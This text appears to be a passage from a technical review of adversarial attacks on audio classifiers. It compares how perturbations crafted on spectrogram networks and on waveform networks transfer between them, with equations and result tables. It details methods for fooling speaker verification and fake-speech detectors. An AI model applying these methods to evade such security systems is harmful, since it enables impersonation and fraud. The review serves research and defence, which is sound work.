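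Those spectrograms came from real signals. An attacked spectrogram is harder to turn into sound because there may be no waveform that matches it exactly. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) states that Griffin-Lim may never produce good audio from an artificially created magnitude spectrogram, no matter how many iterations it runs.

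### Correcting the spectrogram during the attack

Instead of converting the array once at the end, an attacker can correct it after every step. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, did this for networks that classify musical genre from STFT magnitudes. Their CNN reads 513 frequency bins over 100 frames, or about 2.35 seconds of music at a time. Each round of the attack has four steps:

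1. Change the magnitudes slightly in the direction that makes the chosen genre more likely.
2. Set any negative magnitudes to zero.
3. Attach the recording's original phase, convert the array to sound and back, and keep the resulting magnitudes.
4. If the total change exceeds the SNR limit, scale it back to the limit.

As printed, step 1 adds the gradient of the loss for the chosen genre. This would make that genre less likely, so the software presumably subtracts the gradient. Step 3 is a single round of Griffin-Lim that starts from the original phase. It removes the inconsistent part before the next gradient computation, so later steps can compensate for what was removed. Step 4 may bring back a little inconsistency, since a mixture of two valid magnitude spectrograms is not always valid, but the effect should be small if their phases are similar.

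Kereliuk and colleagues ran the attack for up to 100 rounds with an SNR limit of 15 dB, measured on the spectrogram magnitudes. They aimed to leave the network correct on only 10% of clips and to give each chosen label a confidence of at least 90%. On Latin music, the attack cut the CNN's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41 at an average SNR of 15.8 dB. When they accepted 50% confidence and effectively removed the SNR limit, accuracy fell to 0.28 at 11.2 dB.

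In another test, the attack tried to make every answer wrong. The CNN's accuracy fell to 0.21 at an SNR of 9.6 dB. A network without convolutions, which processes one frame at a time, was much easier to fool, with an accuracy of 0.03 at 37.8 dB. Training the CNN on adversarial examples gave it no useful protection, since its accuracy under attack remained 0.21 and the SNR hardly changed.

Kereliuk and colleagues describe the perturbations they put online as "certainly perceptible" but very minor, with the pitches, rhythm and lyrics unchanged. These examples came from attacks on the network without convolutions, at average SNRs of 34.5 dB and 26.8 dB depending on the required confidence, so they aren't evidence of how the louder attacks on the CNN sounded.

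### Undoing the mel pooling

A mel spectrogram lacks fine frequency detail as well as phase. With 64 bands, the attacker has to estimate 257 magnitudes per frame from 64 numbers, and many different sets of magnitudes fit equally well. Suppose, for simplicity, that a band gives equal weight to 20 frequency bins. A tone with an energy of 20 in one bin and a hiss with an energy of 1 in every bin then produce the same band value. If the attacker raises that value by 10%, strengthening the tone or adding hiss around it would match the new value equally well.

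*WaveGuard* (2021), which converts mel spectrograms back to audio as a defence for speech recognisers, attributes the resulting distortion to having to estimate both magnitude and phase. The mel features of the rebuilt audio also differed from those of the original. An attacker who converts a mel spectrogram to sound therefore risks losing some of the perturbation, even when the target network takes mel spectrograms as input.

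The one test of this route on speech is *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018). They attacked a recurrent network that decides whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker, applying FGSM to the 65 mel bands of each frame and rebuilding the speech with Griffin-Lim. To rebuild it more accurately, they started a new 64-millisecond window every 4 milliseconds, so each sample lay in about 16 frames instead of two.

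They then tested perturbations computed on the mel network against a network that reads MFCCs. This second network was 87.5% accurate on the original test set, 81% on clean speech rebuilt with Griffin-Lim and 62.25% on attacked speech rebuilt the same way. If the test clips were the same throughout, the rebuilding accounted for 6.5 percentage points of the loss and the perturbation for another 18.75. Comparing the attacked speech only with the original test set would have made the attack look about a third more effective.

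In Kreuk and colleagues' ABX listening test, eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs of clips and were right 54% of the time, close to chance. Both clips in each pair were rebuilt from mel spectrograms, so the result suggests that listeners could hardly hear the perturbation on top of the reconstruction noise. It doesn't show whether the attacked clips sounded like the original recordings.

### What do SNRs of 42 and 44 dB mean for a mel attack?

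Koerich and colleagues, who used Griffin-Lim for mel spectrograms, measured each attack against the rebuilt clean recording. The last column of this table adds the SNR against the original recording, which is calculated from their averages wherever it says "about":

| Spectrogram | Attack | SNR against the clean rebuild | SNR against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | None | – | Above 90 dB |
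| STFT | FGSM | 14.62 dB | About 14.6 dB |
| STFT | BIM | 20.19 dB | About 20.2 dB |
| Mel | None | – | 8.71 dB |
| Mel | FGSM | 42.69 dB | About 8.7 dB |
| Mel | BIM | 44.21 dB | About 8.7 dB |

Let x be the original, r the clean rebuild and r′ the attacked rebuild. The total distortion is

r′ − x = (r − x) + (r′ − r).

If the original has an RMS of 1 and the rebuild is about as loud, the reconstruction error r − x has an RMS of 0.367. The FGSM perturbation r′ − r has an RMS of only 0.0073, one-fiftieth as much. If the two are unrelated, their combined RMS is

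√(0.367² + 0.0073²) ≈ 0.367,

which again gives 8.7 dB. Even if the perturbation reinforced the reconstruction error at every sample, the SNR would fall only to about 8.5 dB. The mel attacks look at least 22 dB quieter than the STFT attacks when measured against the clean rebuild, but the sound that results is further from the original.

Koerich and colleagues themselves call these mel figures "quite misleading" because the noisy reconstruction masks the perturbation. They left mel audio out of their test of the waveform network for the same reason.

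The 8.71 dB figure also needs some care because individual clips varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.77 dB. Phase errors that nobody can hear also lower the SNR. If Griffin-Lim returned the original waveform with every sign reversed, it would sound the same, but its SNR would be −6 dB. The 42 and 44 dB figures probably depend on the starting phase too, since two runs from unrelated random phases would usually produce waveforms that differ much more than those figures imply.

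### Changing the samples through the front end

The attacker can change the waveform samples directly, which avoids having to reconstruct audio from an altered spectrogram. This requires using the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the front end that computes the spectrogram, such as a log-mel front end.

Let X be the STFT of the current waveform, P = |X|² the energy in each frequency bin, M the mel filter weights, E the energy in each mel band and c the small floor inside the logarithm. The network reads S = log(E + c). The gradient for the energy in frequency bin ω of frame m is

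∂L/∂P[ω, m] = Σ_b (∂L/∂S[b, m]) · M[b, ω] / (E[b, m] + c),

where b runs over the mel bands. Dividing by E + c gives quiet bands a large influence. The gradient for sample n is then

∂L/∂x[n] = Σₘ w[n − mH] · Σ_ω (∂L/∂P[ω, m]) · 2 Re( X[ω, m] · exp(j·2πω(n − mH)/N) ),

where Re takes the real part and N is the window length. X includes the phase of the current waveform, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate it. The sum over m combines the frames that contain the sample.

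If the slope for sample 4,992 is +3 through the earlier frame and −3 through the later one, the total is zero and FGSM leaves the sample unchanged. If the slopes are +3 and −1, the total is +2 and FGSM raises the sample. The attacker therefore resolves any conflict between the slopes before changing the sample. The altered samples are already a sound, so their spectrogram is consistent by definition. The attacker only has to keep them within the permitted range and check that the attack still works after rounding to 16-bit integers.

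Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, used this approach on a CNN that sorts recordings into 41 classes from their log-mel spectrograms. They added a trainable perturbation to the raw audio, passed the sum through the front end and optimised the perturbation with a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack succeeded on 1,479 of 1,600 test recordings. They measured the perturbation directly against the original audio and stopped the optimisation if the SNR fell below 20 dB.

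Working on samples doesn't prevent an attacker from controlling where the perturbation lies in the spectrogram. *MUTE* (2026), which adds perturbations to speech to protect a person's voice from misuse, penalises

‖δ − iSTFT(M ⊙ STFT(δ))‖₂².

Here M is a mask, not the mel filter matrix, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The mask is 1 where the clean speech is strong and less than 1 elsewhere. If the perturbation lies entirely in the strong regions, the mask doesn't change it, so the penalty is zero. The attack uses the inverse STFT only to calculate the penalty, so the final perturbation is still a list of samples.

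### Letting a neural network generate the sound

Two attacks published in June 2026 use a neural network to generate the attacked audio. One perturbs acoustic features and turns them into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from such features. The other perturbs the encoded representation inside an audio codec.

It isn't obvious that an attack would survive a vocoder. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) argues that Griffin-Lim's distortion may weaken an attack, and expects a neural vocoder to turn attacked features back into something closer to genuine speech, since genuine speech is what it learned to produce. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, get around this by including the vocoder in the optimisation. They extract features q from speech with a frozen network called WavLM, add a perturbation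 δ and generate the waveform with a frozen vocoder V:

x′ = V(q + δ), with ‖δ‖ no more than 10% of ‖q‖.

The gradient passes from a speech recogniser back through the vocoder to the perturbation δ, so δ adapts to whatever the vocoder would otherwise remove. Additional penalties discourage jitter in the features and excess energy above 6 kHz. The attack takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording.

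The attack targeted speech recognition, so the results don't apply directly to spoken-command classifiers. On Whisper-small, the model used to compute the attack, the word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. When Liao and colleagues left out the attack objective and kept the rest, the rate was only 6.6%, so the vocoder caused few of the errors. The strongest ordinary waveform attacks raised the rate on the same model further, to 78.84% and 99.52%, so the advantage of perturbing features is in transfer and resistance to defences.

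The attacked speech sounded good by several measures. Its score from NISQA, a neural quality model, fell from 3.71 to 3.53, and people who transcribed it made errors on only 5.47% of words. Ten listeners judged 86% of the clean and attacked pairs indistinguishable. Liao and colleagues compared the attacked speech with clean audio, not with another reconstruction as Kreuk and colleagues did. However, they do not report including identical pairs to check how listeners used the answer options.

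Bhattacharya and colleagues use the Descript Audio Codec instead of a vocoder. Its encoder shortens the waveform's time axis by a factor of about 320, so a one-second command becomes a code of about 50 time steps, each with many values. A trained generator takes this code and an array representing the target word, and changes each value in the code by at most 2. The codec's decoder then turns the altered code into sound. During training, the sound passes through a differentiable STFT, mel and logarithm stage to the classifier, and the gradient returns along the same path to the generator. The codec and classifier stay fixed.

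For spoken commands, the generator was trained on 80,000 clips covering 35 words and tested on 4,273 others. It made the spectrogram transformer misclassify 96.58% of clips, compared with 93.72% for the conditional GAN and 77.60% for Carlini-Wagner. Its targeted success rate was 77.65%, above Carlini-Wagner's 66.22% but below the GAN's 93.56%.

The codec attack's targeted success rate ranged from 94% to nearly 100% on urban sounds, city scenes and speaker verification. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that short words are harder to attack because brief details distinguish them, but the generator alters the code for the whole clip.

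The paper reports no listening test for the attacked audio. Its training method penalises large changes to the code, but a small change there can still be audible after decoding. The paper also doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on clean clips passed through the codec, so compression could have caused some of the untargeted errors. The targeted result is more convincing, because compression alone is very unlikely to make the classifier label more than three-quarters of the clips as whichever word the attacker chose.

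## Does an attack on one kind of network fool the other?

An attack on one kind of network sometimes fools the other. Published transfer rates between spectrogram and waveform networks range from zero to more than 60%, and loudness accounts for much of the spread. Perturbations that people can easily hear often transfer, while nearly silent ones almost never do. A high transfer rate means little, though, unless the study also tested random noise at the same level. The most direct evidence comes from music and environmental sound, while most tests on speech involve at least one network that isn't a plain CNN.

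### From a spectrogram network to a waveform network, on music

Koerich and colleagues used GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second music tracks in ten genres. They cut each track into 21 overlapping five-second segments, trained both networks on two-thirds of the tracks and tested them on the rest. Each network labels the segments one at a time, and the track's genre comes from a majority vote or from adding up the scores. The researchers then gave the waveform network the audio rebuilt, with its original phase, from FGSM and BIM attacks on the spectrogram network. These are the accuracies with added scores:

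| Input | Spectrogram network | Waveform network | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.64% | 77.99% | – |
| Clean, rebuilt from the STFT | – | 78.29% | Above 90 dB |
| Attacked with FGSM | 16.76% | 27.91% | 14.62 dB |
| Attacked with BIM | 9.89% | 33.35% | 20.19 dB |

The paper reports accuracy, not a transfer rate, but a lower limit follows from it. Out of 1,000 tracks, the waveform network labels about 780 correctly before the attack and 279 after FGSM. At least 501 of the 780 must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and more if the perturbation happened to correct any of the other 220. The transfer rate is at least

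(77.99 − 27.91) / 77.99 ≈ 64%.

For BIM the limit is 57%. The same calculation for the spectrogram network gives at least 78% for FGSM and 87% for BIM, so BIM was stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but weaker on the target. FGSM's perturbation had 1.9 times the amplitude of BIM's, which probably helped it transfer. BIM's repeated steps may also have fitted its perturbation more closely to the surrogate. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

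The track-level figures are harder to interpret because neighbouring segments share three-quarters of their audio. If the researchers attacked each segment's spectrogram separately, as the network's five-second input suggests, the altered segments would differ where they overlap and could not be played as one track. The single-segment results avoid this problem and are almost the same, at least 63% for FGSM and 57% for BIM.

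The conversion to sound did not cause the errors, but Koerich and colleagues did not test whether random noise would. A control could raise or lower each spectrogram cell at random, by the same amount as FGSM, and then rebuild the sound in the same way. This control matters because all four listeners could hear the perturbations, which most described as a "small background noise", and a genre classifier may well misjudge a track with that much noise in it, whatever the noise's pattern.

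### Nearly silent perturbations on sound events

Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, found almost no transfer. They used five networks from a public competition in classifying 41 kinds of sound, such as cellos, gunshots and buses. Four read log-mel spectrograms: VGG13, a CNN based on an image network; CRNN, which adds a recurrent layer to VGG13; GCNN, which adds gates to its convolutions; and a DenseNet, whose layers pass on their inputs along with their outputs. The fifth, also a DenseNet, reads the waveform.

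The researchers attacked 246 recordings with untargeted versions of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On the network they were computed for, these attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The table shows how often the same perturbations fooled the other networks, with the two attacks combined:

| Surrogate | VGG13 | CRNN | GCNN | Mel DenseNet | Waveform DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 5.89% | 6.30% | 0.20% | 0% |
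| CRNN | 5.69% | – | 4.88% | 0.41% | 0% |
| GCNN | 9.96% | 6.71% | – | 0.41% | 0% |
| Mel DenseNet | 1.02% | 0.81% | 1.63% | – | 0.20% |
| Waveform DenseNet | 3.05% | 2.03% | 2.85% | 0.61% | – |

Attacks on the mel networks fool the waveform network 0 to 0.2% of the time, and attacks on the waveform network fool the mel networks 0.6 to 3% of the time. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/492, which fits 246 recordings attacked in two ways, so 0.20% is a single clip.

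Subramanian and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer better between similar architectures, because only those made for the mel DenseNet fooled the waveform DenseNet. But this happened on just one clip, which is too little evidence. Results in the other direction also count against the suggestion, since perturbations made for the waveform DenseNet fooled VGG13, CRNN and GCNN several times as often as they fooled the mel DenseNet.

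They also suggest that attacks transfer better between networks with similar inputs, but the table gives mixed support. The waveform DenseNet was a better surrogate against VGG13, CRNN and GCNN than the mel DenseNet was, even though the mel DenseNet takes the same kind of input as those targets. The most likely reason is that the waveform DenseNet's perturbations were louder, with average SNRs of 42 dB for DeepFool and 46 dB for Carlini-Wagner, compared with about 55 dB for the mel DenseNet.

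All of these perturbations are very quiet: at 50 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 1/316 of the recording's. After DeepFool, the average probability of the new label was only 22 to 29% on VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, so the attack had probably moved the recording only just past the point where the surrogate's label changed.

### What happened when the perturbations became louder?

In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues tested the same networks again on 1,600 recordings, with VGG13 as the surrogate. This time they used the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack described earlier. Apart from the 20 dB limit on the SNR, the optimiser stopped only when the chosen label's probability exceeded 95% or after 5,000 steps. The resulting perturbations averaged about 29 dB, some 23 dB louder than those for VGG13 in 2019:

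| Target | 2019, about 52 dB | 2020, about 29 dB | 2020, with the same wrong label as VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| GCNN | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| Mel DenseNet | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Waveform DenseNet | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Transfer to the CRNN and GCNN rose about sevenfold. The counting method also changed, but that can't explain such a rise. The 2020 rates cover only clips on which the attack fooled VGG13 and which the target network had originally labelled correctly. The CRNN's rate would still be about a third if it were counted over all 1,600 recordings.

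The paper concludes that transfer depends on the input transformation. CRNN and GCNN have the same front end as VGG13, with a 1,024-sample window, a hop of 512 samples and 64 mel bands. The mel DenseNet has the same window and number of bands but a hop of 128 samples. The waveform DenseNet has no such front end.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that reading the waveform protects a network. The DenseNets differ from VGG13 in architecture as well as input, while CRNN and GCNN are modified versions of VGG13 by the same team. Most of the drop, from over 40% to 8.9%, is between networks that all read log-mel spectrograms. Switching the DenseNet from mel to waveform input halves the remaining rate, but this is a drop of only another 4.4 percentage points.

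The perturbation moved the CRNN and GCNN towards the attacker's chosen label, but the last column of the table suggests that it disturbed the DenseNets in no particular direction. The chosen label accounted for 57% of the CRNN's errors and 70% of the GCNN's. A fooled network that picked one of the 40 wrong labels at random would match VGG13's wrong label one time in 40. For the mel DenseNet, this gives 8.9% / 40 ≈ 0.2%, which matches the reported rate. The waveform DenseNet's rate is above chance by only a clip or so. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer therefore gains almost nothing from transfer to the DenseNets.

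Transfer also tended to succeed on recordings where the target was less confident before the attack. The waveform DenseNet gave the original label an average probability of 57% on clips that later fooled it, compared with 90% on clips that did not. Subramanian and colleagues call the correlation between this probability and transfer positive, but their averages show the opposite. The successful perturbations were also 2.4 dB louder on average, a small difference given standard deviations of around 6 dB.

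Training the surrogate to imitate the target helped little or not at all. When VGG13 was trained on the mel DenseNet's output probabilities, transfer rose from 8.9% to 12.2% for that DenseNet and from 4.5% to 6.1% for the waveform DenseNet. Training VGG13 on the CRNN's outputs left transfer to the CRNN at 41.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because the imitating networks also trained without mixup, which blends pairs of recordings.

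### Universal perturbations and hybrid networks

Abdoli and colleagues tested transfer among five networks that all read waveforms, using the universal perturbations described earlier. Two of the networks, ENVnet-V2 and SincNet+VGG19, are hybrids with 2D layers. The table gives the share of street-sound recordings whose label changed under the untargeted penalty method, with the loudest perturbation first:

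| Surrogate | SNR | CNN Rand | CNN Gamma | SincNet | ENVnet-V2 | SincNet+VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENVnet-V2 | 18.7 dB | 39.0% | 50.3% | 49.0% | – | 47.9% |
| CNN Rand | 20.4 dB | – | 55.8% | 67.5% | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| CNN Gamma | 20.6 dB | 42.3% | – | 69.8% | 29.5% | 67.2% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 23.6 dB | 25.3% | 19.2% | 34.0% | 19.4% | – |
| SincNet | 30.0 dB | 14.2% | 17.0% | – | 10.3% | 18.5% |

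The three loudest perturbations changed between 47% and 52% of labels on average across the other networks. The average was 24% for the perturbation at 23.6 dB and 15% for the one at 30 dB. The greedy method's louder perturbations also tended to change more labels, but less consistently. The loudest, at 22.9 dB, changed 44% on average. Loudness isn't the only factor, since the perturbation from SincNet, at 24.0 dB, averaged only 19%, while a slightly quieter one from ENVnet-V2 averaged 31%.

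The constant offset discussed earlier may have inflated these SNRs by about 20 dB. It should have affected all rows roughly equally, so their order is probably right. But the perturbations may be so loud that random noise at the same level would cause many of the changes, and Abdoli and colleagues did not test random noise either.

The table shows no clear evidence that perturbations transfer poorly between 1D and 2D layers. CNN Gamma's perturbation changed 67.2% of labels on the hybrid SincNet+VGG19, but only 42.3% on CNN Rand, whose design differs from CNN Gamma's mainly in its first layer. SincNet+VGG19 is the most similar to a spectrogram network of those in the table, but it learns its filters, so the result may not hold for a network with a fixed mel front end.

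Targeted perturbations from the penalty method produced the chosen label on an average of only 13% of recordings, compared with 10% for no perturbation. The greedy method's reported average is 27%, and its highest rate is 53%. Loudness does not easily explain the difference, because the greedy method's targeted perturbations were quieter than the penalty method's for three of the five surrogates. The greedy method's untargeted transfer rate also averages 27%, so the researchers may have counted any changed label as a success in its targeted test.

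### Is there direct evidence on spoken commands?

No published transfer table appears to pair a plain waveform CNN with a plain spectrogram CNN on spoken commands. The closest comes from Deng, Ye and colleagues, in *Time Shuffle*, a 2026 conference paper. They attacked BC-ResNet, a CNN that reads spectrograms, and tried the perturbations on two other networks. Wav2KWS builds on wav2vec 2.0, a speech model in which convolutional layers read the samples and feed a transformer. KWT is a transformer that reads spectrogram features. The test used 350 recordings from Speech Commands, covering all 35 words. These are the shares of wrong answers:

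| Network | Clean | Basic iterative attack | Phoneme-level Time Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-ResNet (surrogate) | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wav2KWS | 13.7% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| KWT | 0.3% | 50.3% | 58.6% |

These rates include mistakes that the networks make without an attack. For the basic attack on Wav2KWS, the transfer rate among originally correct clips is at least

(43.0 − 13.7) / (100 − 13.7) ≈ 34%,

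compared with 50% for KWT. The waveform network was thus harder to fool through transfer, although the uncorrected figures make the two look fairly similar. This fits the idea that a change of input makes transfer harder, but with one target of each kind it could also reflect other differences between the models.

The perturbations were probably audible. The attack took 30 steps of 0.001 per sample, with a limit of 0.03. A sample would move by the full 0.03 if its gradient had the same sign at every step, and typically by √30 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0055 if the signs varied at random. For a command with an RMS of 0.1, these movements would give SNRs of 10 and 25 dB. Deng and colleagues do not compare the attack with random noise.

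Time Shuffle tries to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. The researchers had noticed that BC-ResNet kept 92% of its accuracy when they cut each command into three pieces and shuffled them, so the network must rely largely on short, local features. At each step, their attack therefore adds the gradients from three shuffled copies of the recording:

g = ∇L(x + δ) + ⅓ · Σₘ ∇L(shuffleₘ(x + δ)).

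A change that raises the error only when the sounds come in their original order gets relatively less weight. The version in the table, which shuffles pieces within each phoneme, raised the lower limit from 34% to 49% for Wav2KWS and from 50% to 58% for KWT. It did this without raising the cap on the change to each sample, though the perturbations may still have become louder within that cap.

### Speaker recognition and speech recognition

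Deng and colleagues also tested whether attacks on waveform models transfer to models that normally take spectrogram features. For speaker verification, they computed perturbations on HuBERT, which takes waveform samples as input, and compared the voice profiles that each model produced before and after the attack. The similarity, which is 1 without an attack, fell to 0.05 on HuBERT but only to 0.65 on ECAPA-TDNN and 0.67 on a ResNet. With Time Shuffle, it fell to about 0.6 on ECAPA-TDNN and the ResNet.

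These similarity scores can't be converted into a fooling rate. A verification system accepts a speaker if the similarity exceeds some threshold, and the paper doesn't report whether a system would accept or reject the attacked recordings. It also compares each altered recording with the same recording before the attack. Two different unaltered recordings of one person would score below 1 too, so a score of 0.65 might or might not lead to a rejection.

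In speech recognition, perturbations made to fool wav2vec also harmed other models, but far less than they harmed wav2vec itself. The basic attack raised wav2vec's word error rate from 2% to 144% (the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors). It raised the rate only from 2% to 12.4% on a conformer and from 2.9% to 15.8% on another recogniser, CRDNN. Time Shuffle raised those last two results to 24.5% and 26.3%.

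### Fake-speech detectors

Detectors of fake speech provide a comparison in both directions. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) covers LCNN and SpecRNet, which are spectrogram CNNs, and RawNet3, which reads the waveform. It reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts as many fakes as it rejects genuine recordings. A perfect detector scores 0 and guessing gives 50%. These are averages over nine attack settings:

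| Surrogate | Target | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LCNN (spectrogram) | SpecRNet (spectrogram) | 32.4% |
| SpecRNet (spectrogram) | LCNN (spectrogram) | 20.0% |
| LCNN (spectrogram) | RawNet3 (waveform) | 9.5% |
| RawNet3 (waveform) | LCNN (spectrogram) | 5.7% |

The paper concludes that RawNet3 is both robust to these attacks and a poor surrogate. However, in at least one setting, a perturbation computed on RawNet3 raised SpecRNet's equal error rate to 20.6%. An equal error rate is not a transfer rate, because it includes the detector's ordinary mistakes and its threshold changes when the attack shifts the scores.

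*D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) found the same pattern. Perturbations computed on LCNN fooled SpecRNet more often than RawNet2 or RawNet3. The paper attributes this to the front end, since LCNN and SpecRNet both read linear-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed form of a spectrogram, while the two RawNets read waveform samples. Again, the networks also differ in architecture. *Cross-representation transferable adversarial examples generation for audio classification*, which does not specify that its audio is speech, likewise reports that perturbations made for a waveform surrogate could not fool mel-spectrogram targets.

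The 2025 benchmark of twelve detectors, *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compares how much each attack weakens the waveform and spectrogram groups. This comparison doesn't show whether a perturbation made for one detector would fool another.

### How much of the transfer is ordinary noise?

The 2019 study by Subramanian and colleagues includes a noise control, which the other transfer tests lack. Averaged over the study's five networks, white noise at an SNR of 20 dB succeeded on 21.1% of recordings. FGSM, computed with each network's own gradients, succeeded on 31.1% at the same SNR, only 10 percentage points more than the noise. Both figures may include some recordings that the networks got wrong from the start, since the networks' average error on the full test set was 15%.

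BIM in the music experiment had almost the same SNR and a transfer rate of at least 57%. If white noise had also fooled the music network on 21% of tracks, the remaining 36 points would be real transfer. This estimate is rough because the sounds and networks are different. The 21% can't be applied to the 64% for FGSM, because FGSM's perturbation was more than 5 dB louder and noise at that level would probably have fooled more tracks.

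Noise with no adversarial design can be even more damaging to speech classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.05 lowered the average AUC from 0.75 to 0.52 for the waveform detectors and from 0.86 to 0.48 for the spectrogram detectors, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Why do the studies disagree?

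The results that cross directly between a spectrogram CNN and a waveform CNN line up well by loudness:

| Test | Direction | SNR | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound events, 2019 | Mel to waveform | 49–56 dB | 0–0.2% |
| Sound events, 2019 | Waveform to mel | 42–46 dB | 0.6–3% |
| Sound events, 2020 | Mel to waveform | About 29 dB | 4.5% |
| Music, BIM | STFT to waveform | 20.2 dB | At least 57% |
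| Music, FGSM | STFT to waveform | 14.6 dB | At least 64% |

A simple linear model shows why loudness would matter so much. Let d be the size of the smallest change that fools the target, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A perturbation of size r along the surrogate's gradient moves the recording a distance of only ρr towards the target's decision boundary, so it succeeds if

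r ≥ d / ρ.

The transferred perturbation has to be 20 · log₁₀(1/ρ) dB louder than one made for the target, which is 20 dB when ρ = 0.1. For random noise on a one-second command, ρ is typically 1/√16,000, or about 0.008, which gives the 42 dB found in the earlier linear example. So if a perturbation made for the target works at an SNR of 50 dB, one transferred from the surrogate would work at 30 dB and random noise at 8 dB.

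Real networks are less orderly than the model, as the success of white noise at 20 dB shows. But the model explains why DeepFool and similar attacks transfer so badly. They stop as soon as the surrogate's label changes, so the perturbation is too small to make up for the angle between the two networks' gradients. They can succeed only on recordings that the target was already close to misclassifying. A higher-confidence attack goes further past the surrogate's boundary, and in *D-CAPTCHA++* most of the perturbations that transferred were high-confidence.

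In speech denoising, too, Schwarzer and colleagues found that their psychoacoustically hidden perturbations generally did not transfer between architectures, or even between three trained versions of the same network, Demucs. They contrast this with earlier work in which audible perturbations did transfer. Very quiet perturbations may therefore fail to transfer even between networks with the same architecture and input.

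Loudness can't be the whole explanation, because the music and sound-event tests also used different attacks, networks and numbers of classes (ten for music, 41 for sound events). Differences in how transfer was counted can't explain the gap, because the filter applied in 2020 would normally raise the transfer rate, not lower it.

### What difference does the front end make?

Many changes to a waveform do not affect the input of a network with a mel front end. For very small changes, the conversion of a one-second command from 16,000 samples to 3,904 log-mel values is approximately linear, so there are at least 12,096 independent ways to alter the samples without altering the spectrogram. If a perturbation made for a waveform network pointed in a random direction, on average at most 24% of its energy would affect the spectrogram, a loss of at least 6 dB.

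Phase accounts for part of this. Suppose one STFT cell has a magnitude of 1 and the attacker adds a component with a magnitude of 0.1. If the two are in phase, the magnitude becomes 1.1, a rise of 0.8 dB. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, it becomes

√(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005,

a rise of only 0.04 dB. The waveform has changed by the same amount in both cases, but the spectrogram network receives almost none of the change in the second. Mel pooling hides more, because changes that cancel out within a band leave its value the same.

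In the 2019 results, attacks transferred better from the waveform network to the mel network than the reverse, but the waveform network's perturbations were also about 4 to 14 dB louder. Other things being equal, one might expect better transfer from mel to waveform. A small perturbation computed through the mel front end consists entirely of changes that affect the spectrogram, and a waveform network can respond to all of them, though it may have learned to rely on something else.

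Two mel front ends can also differ enough to hinder transfer. At 32 kHz, VGG13 computes a frame every 16 milliseconds and the mel DenseNet every 4 milliseconds, so about three-quarters of the DenseNet's frames fall between VGG13's. Nothing ensures that an attack on VGG13 works on those frames, although they overlap heavily with VGG13's own. The two networks also normalise their inputs differently, but this may matter less. When Subramanian and colleagues trained VGG13 without normalising its input across the dataset, transfer to CRNN and GCNN fell by only two or three percentage points.

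Esmaeilpour and colleagues passed altered arrays between three image networks and found that different architectures alone do not prevent an attack from transferring when the input is identical. They suggest that attacks transfer better with STFT spectrograms than with MFCCs because the spectrograms contain more information, but they did not test this explanation separately.

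## Can one perturbation be built to fool both kinds of network?

An attacker who has a waveform network and a spectrogram network can compute one perturbation that fools both on most clips, but it works much less often on networks the attacker does not have. Tian and colleagues presented the main study, which used street sounds and ship noise, at a conference in August 2025. An earlier study tried a similar attack on detectors of fake speech.

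### Starting from one surrogate

Tian and colleagues took recordings from UrbanSound8k and from ShipsEar, a collection of underwater recordings of ships. They brought every recording to a length of one second and picked 1,000 clips per dataset at random from those that every model classified correctly. Each attack ran for ten steps and could change no sample by more than 0.01. These are the models:

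| Waveform input | Mel spectrogram input |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 |
| EfficientNet | ShuffleNetV2 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Audio Spectrogram Transformer |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | ResNet-18, adversarially trained |

Several architectures appear on both sides, so input and architecture are less entangled here than in the earlier transfer studies.

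Perturbations computed on the waveform ResNet-18 alone succeeded 96.0% of the time on waveform input and 19.0% on spectrogram input. Those computed on the spectrogram ResNet-18 alone succeeded 23.7% of the time on waveform input and 88.6% on spectrogram input. Tian and colleagues label these figures as averages, but they probably describe only the two ResNet-18s, because the corresponding figures for the joint attacks are identical to the results on those two networks. If so, about a fifth of the perturbations computed on one network also fooled the other, which shares its basic design but takes a different input.

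The rates may understate transfer on ordinary recordings. The models are probably confident on clips that they all classify correctly, and Subramanian and colleagues found less transfer on such clips, on average.

### One loss for two networks

The joint attack runs the current recording through both networks and averages their scores:

E(x) = η · f_w(x) + (1 − η) · f_s(F(x)),

where f_w is the waveform network, f_s the spectrogram network, F the front end and η the waveform network's weight, initially 0.5. The attacker measures the error of the averaged scores and carries its gradient back to the samples through both networks and the front end. The result is a single change to the waveform.

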